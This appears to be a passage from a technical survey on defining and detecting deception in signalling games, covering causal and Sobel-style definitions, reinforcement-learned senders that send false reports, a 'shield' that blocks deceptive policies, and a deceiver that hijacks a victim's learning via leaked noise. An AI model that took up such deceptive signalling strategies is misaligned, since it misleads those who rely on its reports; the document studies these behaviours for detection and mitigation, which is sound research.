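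An agent intends an effect if it chose its action to bring about that effect, and so would have chosen differently if the effect had been certain anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intends to get the money, since he wouldn't start the fire if he were going to get it anyway. The destruction of the car is only a side effect, because he would start the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed without it. In the war game, a weak sender would retreat and earn 3 if it were sure the receiver would hold back. It defends to make the receiver hold back, so it intends that outcome.

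A sender deceives a receiver about a proposition if

1. the sender intends to bring about the receiver's decision
2. the receiver believes the proposition, and it is false
3. the sender does not believe the proposition.

A weak sender that defends meets all three clauses. It defends whether it is strong or weak, so it doesn't count as believing that it is strong, which satisfies the third clause. By the same reasoning, it doesn't count as believing that it is weak either, even though it can observe that it is weak.

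The umpire fails the third clause because he would have called the ball out if he had known it was out. The first clause excludes accidents in transmission. Ward and colleagues describe a submarine that honestly reports the location of a minefield to another submarine, which receives a garbled message and forms a false belief. The sender wanted its partner to avoid the mines, so it didn't intend the decision that the garbled message produced.

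The war game is an odd example in one respect, because strong and weak senders both defend, so defending gives the receiver no information. The probability that the sender is strong is 0.9 both before and after the signal, and the receiver would have held back without it. By the accuracy test, a weak sender here withholds information but misleads nobody. It counts as a deceiver only because it is compared with an honest sender, which would have retreated when weak. In effect, the definition includes Chisholm and Feehan's broader kind of deception, in which the deceiver merely stops someone from learning the truth.

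### A sender trained by reward alone

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, applied the definition to a sender that learned by trial and error while the receiver's rule stayed fixed. In the war game, the sender learned to defend whether it was strong or weak.

They also designed a guessing game that is closer to cheap talk. The state is 0, 1 or 2, and the receiver is rewarded for guessing it. The sender usually benefits from a correct guess too, but in a tenth of rounds it earns more if the receiver guesses the next number up, with 0 following 2. Only the sender knows which rounds these are. It learned to report the true number in ordinary rounds and the next one up in the special rounds. The receiver still does best to follow the reports, because nine out of ten are true.

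A false report meets all three clauses. The sender intends the receiver's wrong guess, because an honest report would serve it just as well if the receiver were going to guess wrong anyway. The receiver acts as though the reported number is true, since it bets on that number and would have bet on another had it known the number was wrong. The sender doesn't act as though the reported number is true. If it did, it would have reported the next number up in a special round. Training gave the sender only a reward, with no description of the receiver.

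The accuracy test leads to the same conclusion in this game. If the number is 0 and the sender reports 1, a receiver that has learned the sender's rule lowers the probability it assigns to 0 from 1/3 to 0.1.

Because the three clauses refer only to behaviour, a program can check them during training. Sahbane and colleagues built a "shield" that tested each improved rule in every possible situation and rejected it if it was deceptive. With the shield, the sender learned the best honest rule in both games. For comparison, they also trained the sender as if it couldn't influence the receiver. That worked in the war game, but in the guessing game the sender had nothing to learn, because its reward came only from the receiver's guess. The shield needs an honest rule to start from, and in larger games it couldn't check every situation.

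### Sobel's definition and the sender's model of its audience

Sobel calls a message deceptive if, according to the sender's model of the receiver, it leads to beliefs further from the truth than another available message would. Write P(· | m) for the full set of probabilities the receiver would hold after message m. In a given state, m is deceptive if there is another message n, which leaves the true state possible, such that

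P(· | m) = p × P(· | n) + (1 − p) × R,

where p is less than 1 and R is some set of probabilities that gives the true state no chance. In other words, the beliefs after m are the beliefs after n diluted with something entirely false. An equivalent test is that, going from n to m, no state's probability shrinks by a larger factor than that of the true state.

In the mixed protocol of the running example, the male's probabilities are (7/9, 2/9, 0) after M1 and (2/9, 7/9, 0) after M2. M1 is deceptive when the female is amphibious, because the probabilities after M1 equal 2/7 times those after M2 plus 5/7 times (1, 0, 0).

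Sobel decided against using the receiver's prior beliefs as the baseline, because a receiver with mistaken expectations might then count as deceived by a message that had no influence on it, and a sender might have no way to avoid deceiving. Under his own definition, a sender always has some message that isn't deceptive, and nobody can deceive a receiver that ignores every message.

He defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning is false. One can recognise a lie from the words and the facts alone, but to recognise deception one also has to know what the listener will conclude. A lie that every listener corrects for, like the overstated house sizes in the earlier example, deceives nobody. A big bet at poker can't be a lie, because it has no literal meaning, but it can deceive an opponent.

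*A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* includes the intention to be believed in its definition of lying, so a liar also needs some idea of the audience. Sobel cites an experiment in which Linda Coleman and Paul Kay asked people whether the speakers in eight short stories had lied. The speaker's intention to deceive affected people's answers, but the speaker's belief that the statement was false affected them more.

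Sobel's distinction between lying and deception is useful for studying agents that invent their own signals. In his scheme, a message with no accepted meaning is neither true nor a lie, but it can still deceive.

Sobel's formula is stricter than it looks, though. Suppose again that the number in the guessing game is 0 and the sender reports 1. A receiver that has learned the sender's rule then gives the numbers 0, 1 and 2 probabilities of (0.1, 0.9, 0). An honest report of 0 would have produced (0.9, 0, 0.1), because the sender also reports 0 in special rounds when the number is 2. Compared with the honest report, the false one lowers the probability of the true number from 0.9 to 0.1, but it lowers the probability of 2 from 0.1 to zero. The second reduction is by a larger factor, so the report isn't deceptive by Sobel's test. It would be deceptive if the receiver took every report as true,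 since it would then rule out the true number. Whether the report counts as deceptive therefore depends on which kind of receiver the sender thinks it is dealing with.

### A buyer that bluffs and a seller that stops trusting it

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulated agents that do model their audience. A buyer enters a maze with an apple at one end and an orange at the other, walks to one of them and eats it. The seller sees the choice and the distances but doesn't know how much the buyer values each fruit. The seller then sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer buys one. The buyer's payoff is the value of the two fruits it eats, minus the distance it walked and the price it paid. The seller's payoff is the price paid. The values of the apple and the orange add up to 10, as do their distances and their prices.

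The buyer is the sender here, because its walk is a signal of what it likes. Alon and colleagues gave the agents increasingly deep models of each other:

| Agent | Model of the other agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Naive buyer | None | Takes whichever fruit is worth more after the walk |
| Trusting seller | A naive buyer | Reads the choice as a sincere sign of preference |
| Bluffing buyer | A trusting seller | Chooses partly to influence the prices |
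| Sceptical seller | A bluffing buyer | Discounts choices that a bluffer would make |
| Final buyer | A sceptical seller | Finds little room for further tricks |

Suppose the buyer values the orange at 9.5 and the apple at 0.5, and the orange is nine steps away and the apple one. A naive buyer walks to the orange and gains 0.5. A trusting seller concludes that the orange must be worth more than 9 to the buyer and prices it just below that. If the buyer bluffed by taking the apple, it would lose 0.5, leaving it 1 worse off than if it had walked to the orange. But the seller would conclude that the orange was worth less than 9. If it then charged 5 for the orange, the buyer would save nearly 4.

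In the simulations, the bluffing buyer took an apple within about two steps, however little it liked apples. The sceptical seller learned nothing from that choice and set the same price for both fruits. But if the buyer walked to the more distant fruit, the seller took this as strong evidence that the buyer liked that fruit, because a bluffer would rarely do so. The final buyer mostly had to behave like the bluffing one, with small additional tricks when the two fruits were about equally far away.

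No agent received a reward for hiding or distorting anything. Alon and colleagues attribute the deception to a model of the other agent combined with a conflict over payoffs. However, the agents planned their best choices from models the experimenters supplied, and each pair interacted only once, so they didn't discover each other's reasoning through experience.

Each agent also assumed that its partner reasoned exactly one level less deeply than it did, which can be a harmful mistake. In related simulations, *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* found that overcautious agents suspected honest partners of trickery and did worse as a result. A receiver's distrust is therefore poor evidence that the sender has deceived it.

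### Can a simpler learner deceive?

Alon and colleagues distinguish deception that an agent plans by modelling another agent's inferences from deception that it learns by trial and error. Most deception in AI research is of the second type. The senders that Sahbane and colleagues trained learned to deceive this way, and they met the causal-game definition without any explicit model of the receiver, so that definition doesn't require one.

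Sobel's definition is harder to apply to senders made of urns. His formula contains only the receiver's probabilities, which an experimenter can calculate from the protocol. If the experimenter's calculation is enough, a sender made of urns can deceive. But so can a sender that picks the wrong signal while exploring, because the formula does not include the reason for the choice. The definition then fails the error requirement. If the sender itself must have a model of the receiver, neither sender counts as deceptive. Sobel describes deception as deliberate and evaluates it from the sender's point of view, so the stricter reading seems closer to what he had in mind.

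A network could form some model of its receiver without anyone building one in. Fast adaptation would be one sign of this. A buyer that plans with a model can change its choice as soon as it learns that the seller is sceptical, whereas an urn sender has to lose many rounds first.

### Acting on a proposition without believing it

Defining belief by behaviour can make an honest act count as deception. Suppose a customer's only decision is whether to buy fire insurance. The customer would buy it if they knew that their house would burn down, and wouldn't if they knew that it would not. By the definition, anyone who buys fire insurance therefore believes that their house will burn down. An honest broker who sells a sensible policy intends the purchase and doesn't act as though the house will burn. If the house never burns, all three clauses hold, and the sale counts as deception.

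The definition gives the wrong result here because a small probability can be enough to make someone act. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that treating belief as all-or-nothing may measure deception less precisely than a continuous scale would. The second clause could also require that the receiver's probabilities have moved away from the truth. The broker would then not count as deceptive, but neither would the weak sender in the war game.

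The definition can also miss misleading signals. In the mixed protocol, M1 from an amphibious female makes the male think she is probably terrestrial, but he goes to the beach. He would have chosen dry land if he had known she was terrestrial. He doesn't act on any false proposition about her type, so by this definition she doesn't deceive him.

The table compares the definitions for a receiver that knows the sender's rule, using the earlier scores for accuracy.

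| Signal | Less accurate than no signal? | Causal-game definition | Sobel's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Guilty" for an innocent defendant | Yes | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Weak sender defends | No | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| False report in the guessing game | Yes | Deceptive | Not deceptive |
| M1 from an amphibious female, mixed protocol | Yes | Not deceptive | Deceptive |
| M1 from an amphibious female, pooled protocol | No | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |

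The last verdict assumes the sender has only two signals. If there were a third, unused signal that the male would take to mean "amphibious", Sobel would count the pooled M1 as deceptive too.

The third clause has a similar weakness. Suppose an umpire has taken a bribe to call every ball in, and he mistakenly believes one of them was in. He would have made the same call whatever he believed, so by the behavioural test he doesn't believe the ball was in, and his call counts as deception. By Carson's definition it isn't deception, because he said what he believed.

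According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), deception requires an agent to mislead another while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts. A sender that always defends might fail this requirement, because its network could have learned to ignore its own strength. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in taking the more permissive view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps us predict its behaviour. On that view, we should attribute to the insurance customer whatever belief best predicts all of their choices. Someone who buys insurance but doesn't move their furniture out probably doesn't expect a fire. A sender-receiver game with only one decision gives an observer much less behaviour from which to infer a belief.

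### Does intention collapse into sender benefit?

In cheap talk, the formal definition of intention turns out to be close to a benefit condition. Let U(π) be the sender's expected payoff from its actual rule π, and let π′ be some other rule it could have followed. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act*, the sender intends a set of outcomes if fixing them as they are under π would make π′ at least as good, so that

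U(π) ≤ U(π′ with those outcomes fixed),

and no smaller set would do.

The sender's payoff in cheap talk depends only on the state and the receiver's act, so once we fix the acts, every rule earns the same and the inequality always holds. If π′ earns at least as much as π, we don't need to fix anything, so the smallest set is empty and the sender intends nothing. If π earns more, the set must contain some of the receiver's acts. So the sender intends to influence the receiver, relative to π′, exactly when U(π) > U(π′), which is the condition for sender benefit with π′ as the baseline.

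Attributing intention also requires choosing a baseline. An amphibious female who sends M1 in the mixed protocol counts as intending the male to go to the beach if M1 is compared with M3, but not if it is compared with M2, which earns her just as much. Intention covers white liars and practical jokers because a person's "payoff" can include anything they want. A trained sender's payoff is usually its reward, so much of this extra coverage is lost.

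The inequality alone doesn't meet the error requirement either. An untrained sender that gives false alarms at random may earn more than an honest one, and would then count as intending to scare the receiver. Ward and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the agent chose its rule to maximise its payoff. For a trained sender, evidence for that assumption has to come from its training history or from how it adapts to changes.

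Ward and colleagues also offer a purely behavioural test, in which an experimenter guarantees the outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. In cheap talk, this test can fail for the same reason as the retraining test: when every signal earns the same reward, the sender has no incentive to change. They prove that the two versions of intention agree if the agent always adapts optimally and departs from the alternative rule only for a strict gain. A sender that keeps its old signal when all signals earn the same doesn't meet the second condition. A small penalty for each misleading signal would break the tie, as does the extra point that a weak sender gets for retreating in the war game.

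A change in behaviour can also have other causes. Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did so. When the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Naming the explosive probably made the model treat the request as dangerous, but the test, read literally, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make it.

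The behavioural test can still detect differences in intention that reward alone does not reveal. Ward and colleagues apply it to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of each level. An agent trained on those levels ran past a coin placed directly in front of it and continued to the end. An agent trained with coins in varied positions went to the coin wherever it was. Training had rewarded both agents for reaching coins, but only the second passed the test for intending to get one.

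A similar experiment could separate intention from benefit in a sender that gives false alarms to get food. During training, the receiver would always be nearby, so every successful false alarm would earn a reward. Afterwards, the experimenter would let the sender see that the receiver had already left. If the sender stopped giving the alarm, that would be evidence that it had used the alarm to make the receiver leave. If it still gave the alarm whenever there was food, training would have reinforced a habit that misled the receiver, without giving the sender the intention to drive the receiver away.

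## Whether deception lasts when the receiver keeps learning

Most of the receivers discussed so far either followed a fixed rule or already knew the sender's rule. A receiver that is still learning can stop responding to a misleading signal, which then no longer benefits the sender.

Training makes the prosecutor's false "guilty" more common, and this can continue until the judge does better to acquit everyone. A true "guilty" then stops working too, and because every signal leads to acquittal, the prosecutor gets the same reward whichever signal it sends.

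When the agents' interests are completely opposed, the receiver gains nothing by heeding any signal at equilibrium, so the sender can't use signals to deceive it. If the signals did help the receiver, the sender would switch to noise, which it can always do.

### How much a biased sender can convey

Interests are usually only partly opposed. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) shows that in this case there is a limit on how many intervals a biased sender can signal. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected incorrect statements in its proof that these interval equilibria exist, but the theorem stands.

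In the standard example, the state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver loses the square of the distance between its act and the state, and the sender loses the square of the distance between that act and a point b above the state. When the receiver learns only that the state is in some interval, its best act is the interval's midpoint.

At the boundary between two intervals, the sender must be indifferent between the two signals, since otherwise it would shift the boundary. The act it wants there, the boundary plus b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. This makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest has length L, the N intervals together have length

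NL + 4b × [1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)] = NL + 2bN(N − 1) = 1.

L must be positive, so 2bN(N − 1) must be less than 1. The table gives the finest equilibrium for three biases.

| Bias b | 2bN(N − 1) | Intervals | Receiver's acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6 for N = 3, 1.2 for N = 4 | 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, 0.47 to 1 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 for N = 2, 1.2 for N = 3 | 0 to 0.3, 0.3 to 1 | 0.15, 0.65 |
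| 0.25 | 0 for N = 1, exactly 1 for N = 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.50 |

The receiver's average loss is 0.083 with no information, 0.031 when b is 0.1 and 0.016 when b is 0.05. The sender's average loss is always b² more than the receiver's, so before the state is known, both prefer the finest partition.

These vague signals withhold information without misleading the receiver. Because the sender always uses the same signal in a given state, the signal can't make the true state less likely. When b is 0.1, for example, the signal for the upper interval rules out only states below 0.3 and makes every state above 0.3 more likely by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

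The receiver can still lose by acting on a signal that doesn't mislead it. If the state is 0.5, a receiver with no information happens to choose the right act, but the signal moves its act to 0.65. The signal makes the act worse whenever the state is between 0.3 and 0.575, which is 27.5 per cent of the time. The receiver keeps acting on the signal because it gains more in the other states than it loses in these.

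### A sender that never settles

Learning may not reach an equilibrium even when one exists. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) studied what a reinforcement learner does in this game.

Their version has K equally likely states, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and K messages. The sender keeps a table with an estimate Q(x, m) of what each message m earns in each state x. After earning u from a message, it updates the entry for that message and state:

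new Q(x, m) = (1 − α) × old Q(x, m) + α × u,

where α sets the speed of learning. (Their full rule adds a term for future rounds, but since states are drawn independently, it doesn't favour any message.) The sender converts its estimates into probabilities with a softmax, which becomes sharper over time, and occasionally picks a message at random.

The receiver knows the sender's current rule and chooses the average state given the message, though it can't tell when the sender is exploring. It doesn't learn by trial and error or try to teach the sender. In an appendix, Calvano and his co-authors show that their theorems still hold if the receiver has to learn, provided it learns faster than the sender.

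In the first simulations the bias was zero, so the sender and receiver had the same interests. With 21 states, all 1,000 simulations from each of two starting points settled down. Communication achieved at least 98 per cent of the gain available from full disclosure, but never all of it, even when the sender started out fully honest. Because some messages are random, the receiver hedges by choosing acts closer to the middle than it would if every message were reliable. The sender learns to compensate by exaggerating. If the message for 0.1 produces an act of 0.14 and the message for 0.05 produces an act of 0.09, both agents do better when the sender uses the message for 0.05 in state 0.1. An agent can therefore learn to exaggerate without any conflict of interest.

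Calvano and his co-authors proved that when the bias is above 1 / (2(K − 1)), the probability that learning settles near any equilibrium is zero, provided that exploration and the softmax's final randomness are low enough. For 21 states, the threshold is 0.025. They also proved that this learner can settle only near an equilibrium, so under these conditions it never settles.

The equilibrium partition doesn't last because it leaves some messages unused. When b is 0.1, the finest partition in the continuous game needs only two messages. The sender uses the others only when exploring, about equally often in every state, so the receiver learns nothing from them and responds with 0.5. When the state is 0.4, the sender wants 0.5, but the equilibrium message gets a response of 0.65. The sender therefore learns to use a spare message in that state, and the partition breaks up. Using several messages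 for the same interval doesn't prevent this, because learning amplifies small differences in how often the sender uses each one in each state.

In simulations with 21 states and biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender's behavior ended up cycling. It used stable, vague messages for the highest states. Below some cutoff, its messages came close to revealing the state, but their meanings kept changing. In each of these states, the sender learned to use a message that belonged to a higher state. Eventually a message fell out of use, the receiver responded to it with an act near the middle, and the sender adopted it for states near the middle. Calvano and his co-authors call this pattern an "escalator".

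On average, both agents earned more in these cycles than in the best equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán treats the bound on the number of intervals as a hard limit on what trained agents can communicate, arguing that a protocol that isn't an equilibrium won't survive training. The cycles contradict that limit, because the changing protocols convey more than any equilibrium could, even though no single one survives.

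### Which phases of a cycle are deceptive?

This example follows one message, M, through part of a cycle and ignores most of the other states. Suppose there are 21 equally likely states, the bias is 0.1 and the sender at first uses M only when the state is 0.3. When the state is 0.2, the sender does best with an act of 0.3, so it starts to use M there too. As it does this more often, the receiver's response to M falls towards 0.25. That is too low for the sender when the state is 0.3, so it switches there to a message that draws a higher act.

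| Phase | State | How often the sender uses M | Probability of that state after M | Effect on the sender's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation begins | 0.2 | 4% in 0.2, always in 0.3 | 3.8% | Above its average |
| Imitation is complete | 0.2 | Always in both | 50% | Equal to its average |
| The higher state leaves | 0.3 | Always in 0.2, 4% in 0.3 | 3.8% | Below its average |
| M falls out of use | Any | Only when exploring | 4.8% | Usually below its average |
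| A middle state adopts M | 0.4 | More often in 0.4 than elsewhere | Above 4.8% | Above its average |

Only the first phase combines a misleading signal with sender benefit. M makes the true state, 0.2, less likely and produces almost exactly the act that is best for the sender, whereas an honest message would have produced an act of 0.2. Reward reinforces M in this phase because the receiver takes the state to be 0.3, so M also meets the functional definition.

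This phase is short. By the logarithmic rule, M stops misleading the receiver once the sender uses it in more than 5 per cent of the rounds in which the state is 0.2. By the Brier rule, it stops at about 45 per cent. As in Game 3, a new use of a signal misleads the receiver during only part of its spread, and after that the signal is merely vague.

In the third phase, M misleads the receiver just as much, but the sender earns less from M than from its other messages. M is left over from an earlier protocol, and learning is already removing it. An observer who looked only at the receiver's probabilities would judge both phases the same way.

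Receiver cost depends on the baseline even in the first phase. When the state is 0.2, the receiver would choose 0.5 with no signal but chooses about 0.296 after M, which is much closer to the truth. M therefore leaves the receiver worse off only compared with full information or an honest message. A weakness of the accuracy scores is that they count 0.3 and 0.9 as equally wrong in this state, so they can classify a signal as misleading even if it brings the receiver's estimate much closer to the truth.

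### Earlier experiments with conflicting interests

In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks as sender and receiver. The sender sees its own target, a random point on a circle. The receiver's target is b degrees further round, but the receiver sees only the sender's message before choosing a point. Each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target. Without communication, both have an average loss of 90 degrees.

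The two losses add up to at least b, whatever point the receiver chooses. If the agents split this minimum equally, each would gain 90 − b/2 degrees from communicating, or 60 degrees when b is 60. When b is 180, any gain for one agent is an equal loss for the other.

With one-symbol messages, the agents learned to communicate at moderate biases. Both usually did better than without communication, and the receiver did slightly better than the sender. Their total gain shrank as the bias grew and was negligible by 120 degrees, although an even division would still have gained each of them 30. At 180 degrees, no informative communication lasted. The agents generally did not settle on one protocol, which fits the later results on cycles.

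Some information transfer is possible in theory even at 180 degrees. Noukhovitch and his co-authors cite Elliott Wagner's 2012 proof that agents whose behaviour never converges can sustain some in a game of pure conflict.

When the messages were single numbers instead of symbols and the bias was high, the receiver came close to its own target, while the sender's loss was usually close to the bias, b. Compared with silence, the receiver therefore gained nearly 90 degrees at a bias of 120 degrees, and the sender lost about 30. This is the reverse of deception as defined here, because the receiver is well informed and the sender is worse off, though Noukhovitch and colleagues call it manipulation. A small change to how the sender's network controlled the randomness of its messages made the two losses much more even, so the sender's poor results may have come from difficulty in learning rather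 than from the conflict of interest.

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, gave pairs of agents a pool of items to divide. Each agent knew only how much it valued each item itself. They took turns proposing a division, and either could accept the other's latest proposal. In some versions they could see each other's proposals, which were binding if accepted. In others the proposals were hidden, and the agents could exchange only strings of arbitrary symbols or nothing. The table gives their joint reward as a fraction of the maximum.

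| Agents and time limit | Visible proposals | Cheap talk | No channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested, random limit | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Self-interested, ten turns | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Shared reward, random limit | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Shared reward, ten turns | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

In the main experiment, which used the random turn limit, self-interested agents gained nothing from cheap talk. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol whatever the items were, so these couldn't mislead a receiver. Cao and her co-authors concluded that cooperation may be necessary for language to emerge. The large gain with a ten-turn limit fits that conclusion less well, although a joint score can't show whether the messages carried any information.

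Noukhovitch and colleagues reran the negotiation and reached a different explanation. Without a channel, the agent that moved first took nearly everything, and adding cheap talk changed almost nothing. They then replaced the symbols by letting each agent choose which parts of its real proposal to reveal. The second agent revealed its proposals and the first hid its own. The first agent did best without communication, so it learned to withhold information, which doesn't require misleading anyone.

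They then changed the rules so that the negotiation ended only when an agent repeated the other's last proposal, which made silence equally bad for both agents. With cheap talk, each agent earned more on average than without a channel. Signals in particular rounds could still have been misleading, but neither experiment measured this.

### What can keep deception going

The simplest way for deception to last is for the receiver not to learn. In the guessing game described earlier, the receiver followed a fixed rule, so it would have responded to messages in the same way however often the sender lied.

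A receiver that keeps learning can still be deceived if it learns too slowly. Suppose a sender reports a number and has a bias of 0.1, meaning it wants the receiver's act to be 0.1 above the true state. If the receiver takes reports literally at first, the sender gets the act it wants by adding 0.1 to the state. Once the receiver learns to subtract 0.1, the sender adds 0.2, and so on. If the sender always adjusts first, the receiver's act is 0.1 too high in most rounds, however much it has learned, but the sender gains nothing if the receiver always adjusts first. On a scale that ends at 1, the reports eventually cluster at the maximum and can no longer distinguish the states.

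Calvano and his co-authors leave slower receivers to future research. They expect the sender to overcorrect for a response that has already changed, making the cycles wider or causing communication to collapse into babbling. If they are right, a slow receiver would prolong each deception but might also end communication sooner.

Deception can also last if the receiver can't tell senders apart. The firefly's flash, for example, still attracts males after they have adapted. Suppose half of all goods are sound, and a buyer gains 1 from a sound purchase and loses 2 from a bad one. If one seller in ten calls everything sound and the rest are honest, 91 per cent of the goods described as sound are sound, and buying them gains 0.73 on average. The buyer should stop only when more than half of the sellers call everything sound. A lone seller who did this would lose the buyer's trust, but an anonymous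 one is still believed because the other sellers are honest.

This protection lasts only if something keeps the other sellers honest. If they each learn from their own sales, they will find that lying earns more, until more than half of them lie and the buyer ignores their claims. *Photinus* females have no such incentive to lie, because they and the males both benefit from the same male response.

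In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, a learner earned more when it could identify its partners. They trained a self-interested agent against a community of ten, in which only one agent had a shared reward. When proposals were visible and the self-interested agent moved first, it earned 0.81 of its maximum against that partner if the agents were anonymous and 0.96 if they had name tags. The name tags helped it exploit a generous partner, and a receiver could similarly use them to discount signals from a dishonest sender.

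Finally, deception can last because the signal is still worth following on average. In the mixed protocol of the running example, M1 sometimes misleads the male, but he does better on average by responding to it. He already knows the sender's rule, so further learning would not change his response. In the guessing game, too, a receiver free to learn would still follow the reports.

In the guessing game and the firefly case, the signal misleads only so often, even if the sender shows no restraint. The sender in the guessing game gains from a false report in only a tenth of rounds, and the number of *Photuris* limits how often fireflies meet the false signal. The prosecutor's lie has no such limit, because the prosecutor gains from it whenever the defendant is innocent.

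### Exploiting how an opponent learns

Learning from outcomes doesn't always protect an agent from deception, because another agent can interfere with the learning. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) describes how to do this without sending any signal.

Two players each choose an action, and each player's cost depends on both actions. Neither knows the formula for its cost, so each adds a small random change to its action, observes the cost and gradually moves in directions that seem to lower it. If the players' random changes are independent, the effects of the other player's changes average out, and each player learns how its own action affects its cost.

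The deceiver gets a leak, which may be noisy and intermittent, about the victim's current random change. It adds a scaled copy of the leaked signal to its own action. The two players now tend to move together, and the victim attributes the combined effect to its own change. On average, and apart from a small error that is present even without deception, the victim's estimate becomes

effect of its own action + c × Γ × effect of the deceiver's action,

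where both effects are on the victim's cost, c is the strength of the copying and Γ measures how closely the leak tracks the victim's change. (With several action components, Γ is a matrix.) For example, suppose raising the victim's action by 1 lowers its cost by 2, while raising the deceiver's action by 1 raises the victim's cost by 3. If c is 0.8 and Γ is 1, the victim's estimate is −2 + 0.8 × 3, or +0.4. The victim concludes that it should lower its action when it should raise it.

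Tang and his co-authors proved that both players settle close to a new steady state if the copying isn't too strong, and that in many games the deceiver can lower its own cost by choosing the right strength. In their example, two players divide their demand between two shared resources, and the leak is available 75 per cent of the time. The deceiver's cost is about 1.15 lower than at the ordinary equilibrium, and their formula implies that the victim's cost is about 0.8 higher.

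Continued learning doesn't help the victim, because every new observation contains the same error. In simulations, breaking the link between the two random changes returned the players to the ordinary equilibrium. This happened when the leak arrived one round late, and when the victim randomly reversed its change or drew a new one after the leak.

The deceiver gains, the victim loses and the error isn't accidental, so the case meets most of the conditions for deception. Whether the victim is misled has to be measured differently, because there is no hidden state and the victim instead wrongly estimates the effect of its own action. Tang and colleagues built the trick into the deceiver rather than letting it learn the trick through reward, so their result shows that such deception can last, but not that agents would learn it.

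## Testing trained agents, and what reported cases show

In the last example, the experimenters programmed the deception. Other researchers report agents that acquired misleading signals through training or artificial selection. Researchers have to check that such agents are communicating at all before asking whether their signals deceive anyone.

### Signals that nobody acts on

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend on what it observes or does, and another agent shows positive listening if those messages change its behaviour. One would expect signalling to develop only where another agent listens, since an ignored message earns the sender no reward.

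They found otherwise. In their game, two neural networks see the same payoffs, exchange symbols at no cost and then act at the same time. Neither knows anything about the payoffs that the other doesn't, so a message can only help by revealing what its sender is about to do. When the payoffs were the same in every round, the agents didn't learn to communicate. When the payoffs changed at random, the messages began to match the senders' next actions. The table gives the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, for games with two, four and eight actions.

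| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| A random message replaces every message before it arrives | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| No training of the message output | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

In the second condition, no agent received a real message, yet the messages matched the actions about as well as in ordinary training. Lowe and colleagues attribute this to messages and actions coming from the same hidden layers, which had learned to sort the payoff tables by the best action. Even an untrained message output reflected some of that sorting. When messages and actions came from separate networks, the match almost disappeared.

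They also changed the messages in trained pairs of agents and recorded what the other agent did. The change made practically no difference in 89 per cent of the two-action games and at least 98 per cent of the larger ones.

Such messages could easily look deceptive. Suppose the two actions are equally common, and an agent sends message 1 in 90 per cent of the rounds in which it takes action 1 and in 10 per cent of the rounds in which it takes action 2. When it sends message 1 and then takes action 2, an observer who knows the pattern will have lowered their estimate of the probability of action 2 from 50 to 10 per cent. The sender may also get a high reward in that round. But if the other agent ignores the message, it isn't misled, and the message contributes nothing to the sender's reward.

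To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues keep a round fixed, substitute each possible message and see how the receiver's choices change. In its usual form, the measure is

influence = Σ p(m) Σ p(a | m) log2 [p(a | m) / p(a)],

where the first sum runs over messages and the second over acts, p(m) is how often the sender uses message m, and p(a) is the average of p(a | m) over the messages. If an alarm and silence are equally common, and the receiver flees 90 per cent of the time after the alarm and 10 per cent after silence, the influence is 0.53 bits. If it flees equally often after both, the influence is zero.

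The calculation of a message's influence has to treat each round separately when the receiver knows something besides the message. Suppose the sender always announces its next action truthfully and the receiver chooses the best response. That response depends on the payoff table, so over many random tables each announcement leads to each response about equally often. Pooling all the rounds would therefore show no influence, even though the receiver uses every message.

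Influence over a whole channel doesn't show that the misleading signals matter. In the mixed protocol of the running example, the male receives M1, M2 and M3 each a third of the time. He goes to the beach after M1 or M2 and to the water after M3, so the influence is 0.92 bits, all of which comes from the contrast with M3. Replacing M1 with M2 would change his probabilities but not his behaviour.

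### What happens when an experimenter changes a message

The next step is to measure each agent's reward with and without the signal. Silencing the channel can disrupt a receiver that has always had messages. Lowe and colleagues add that the receiver's reward may fall even if the messages contained no useful information. It is safer to substitute a message that the receiver knows well.

Each substitute for M1 is a different baseline. The table shows the effect of replacing M1 when an amphibious female would send it in the mixed protocol, with the male's responses unchanged.

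| Message the male receives | His act | Sender's payoff | Receiver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, as sent | Beach | 10 | 8 |
| M2, which is more informative | Beach | 10 | 8 |
| M3, the signal for aquatic females | Water | 2 | 10 |
| A random signal, each with probability 1/3 | Beach 2/3, water 1/3 | 7.3 | 8.7 |

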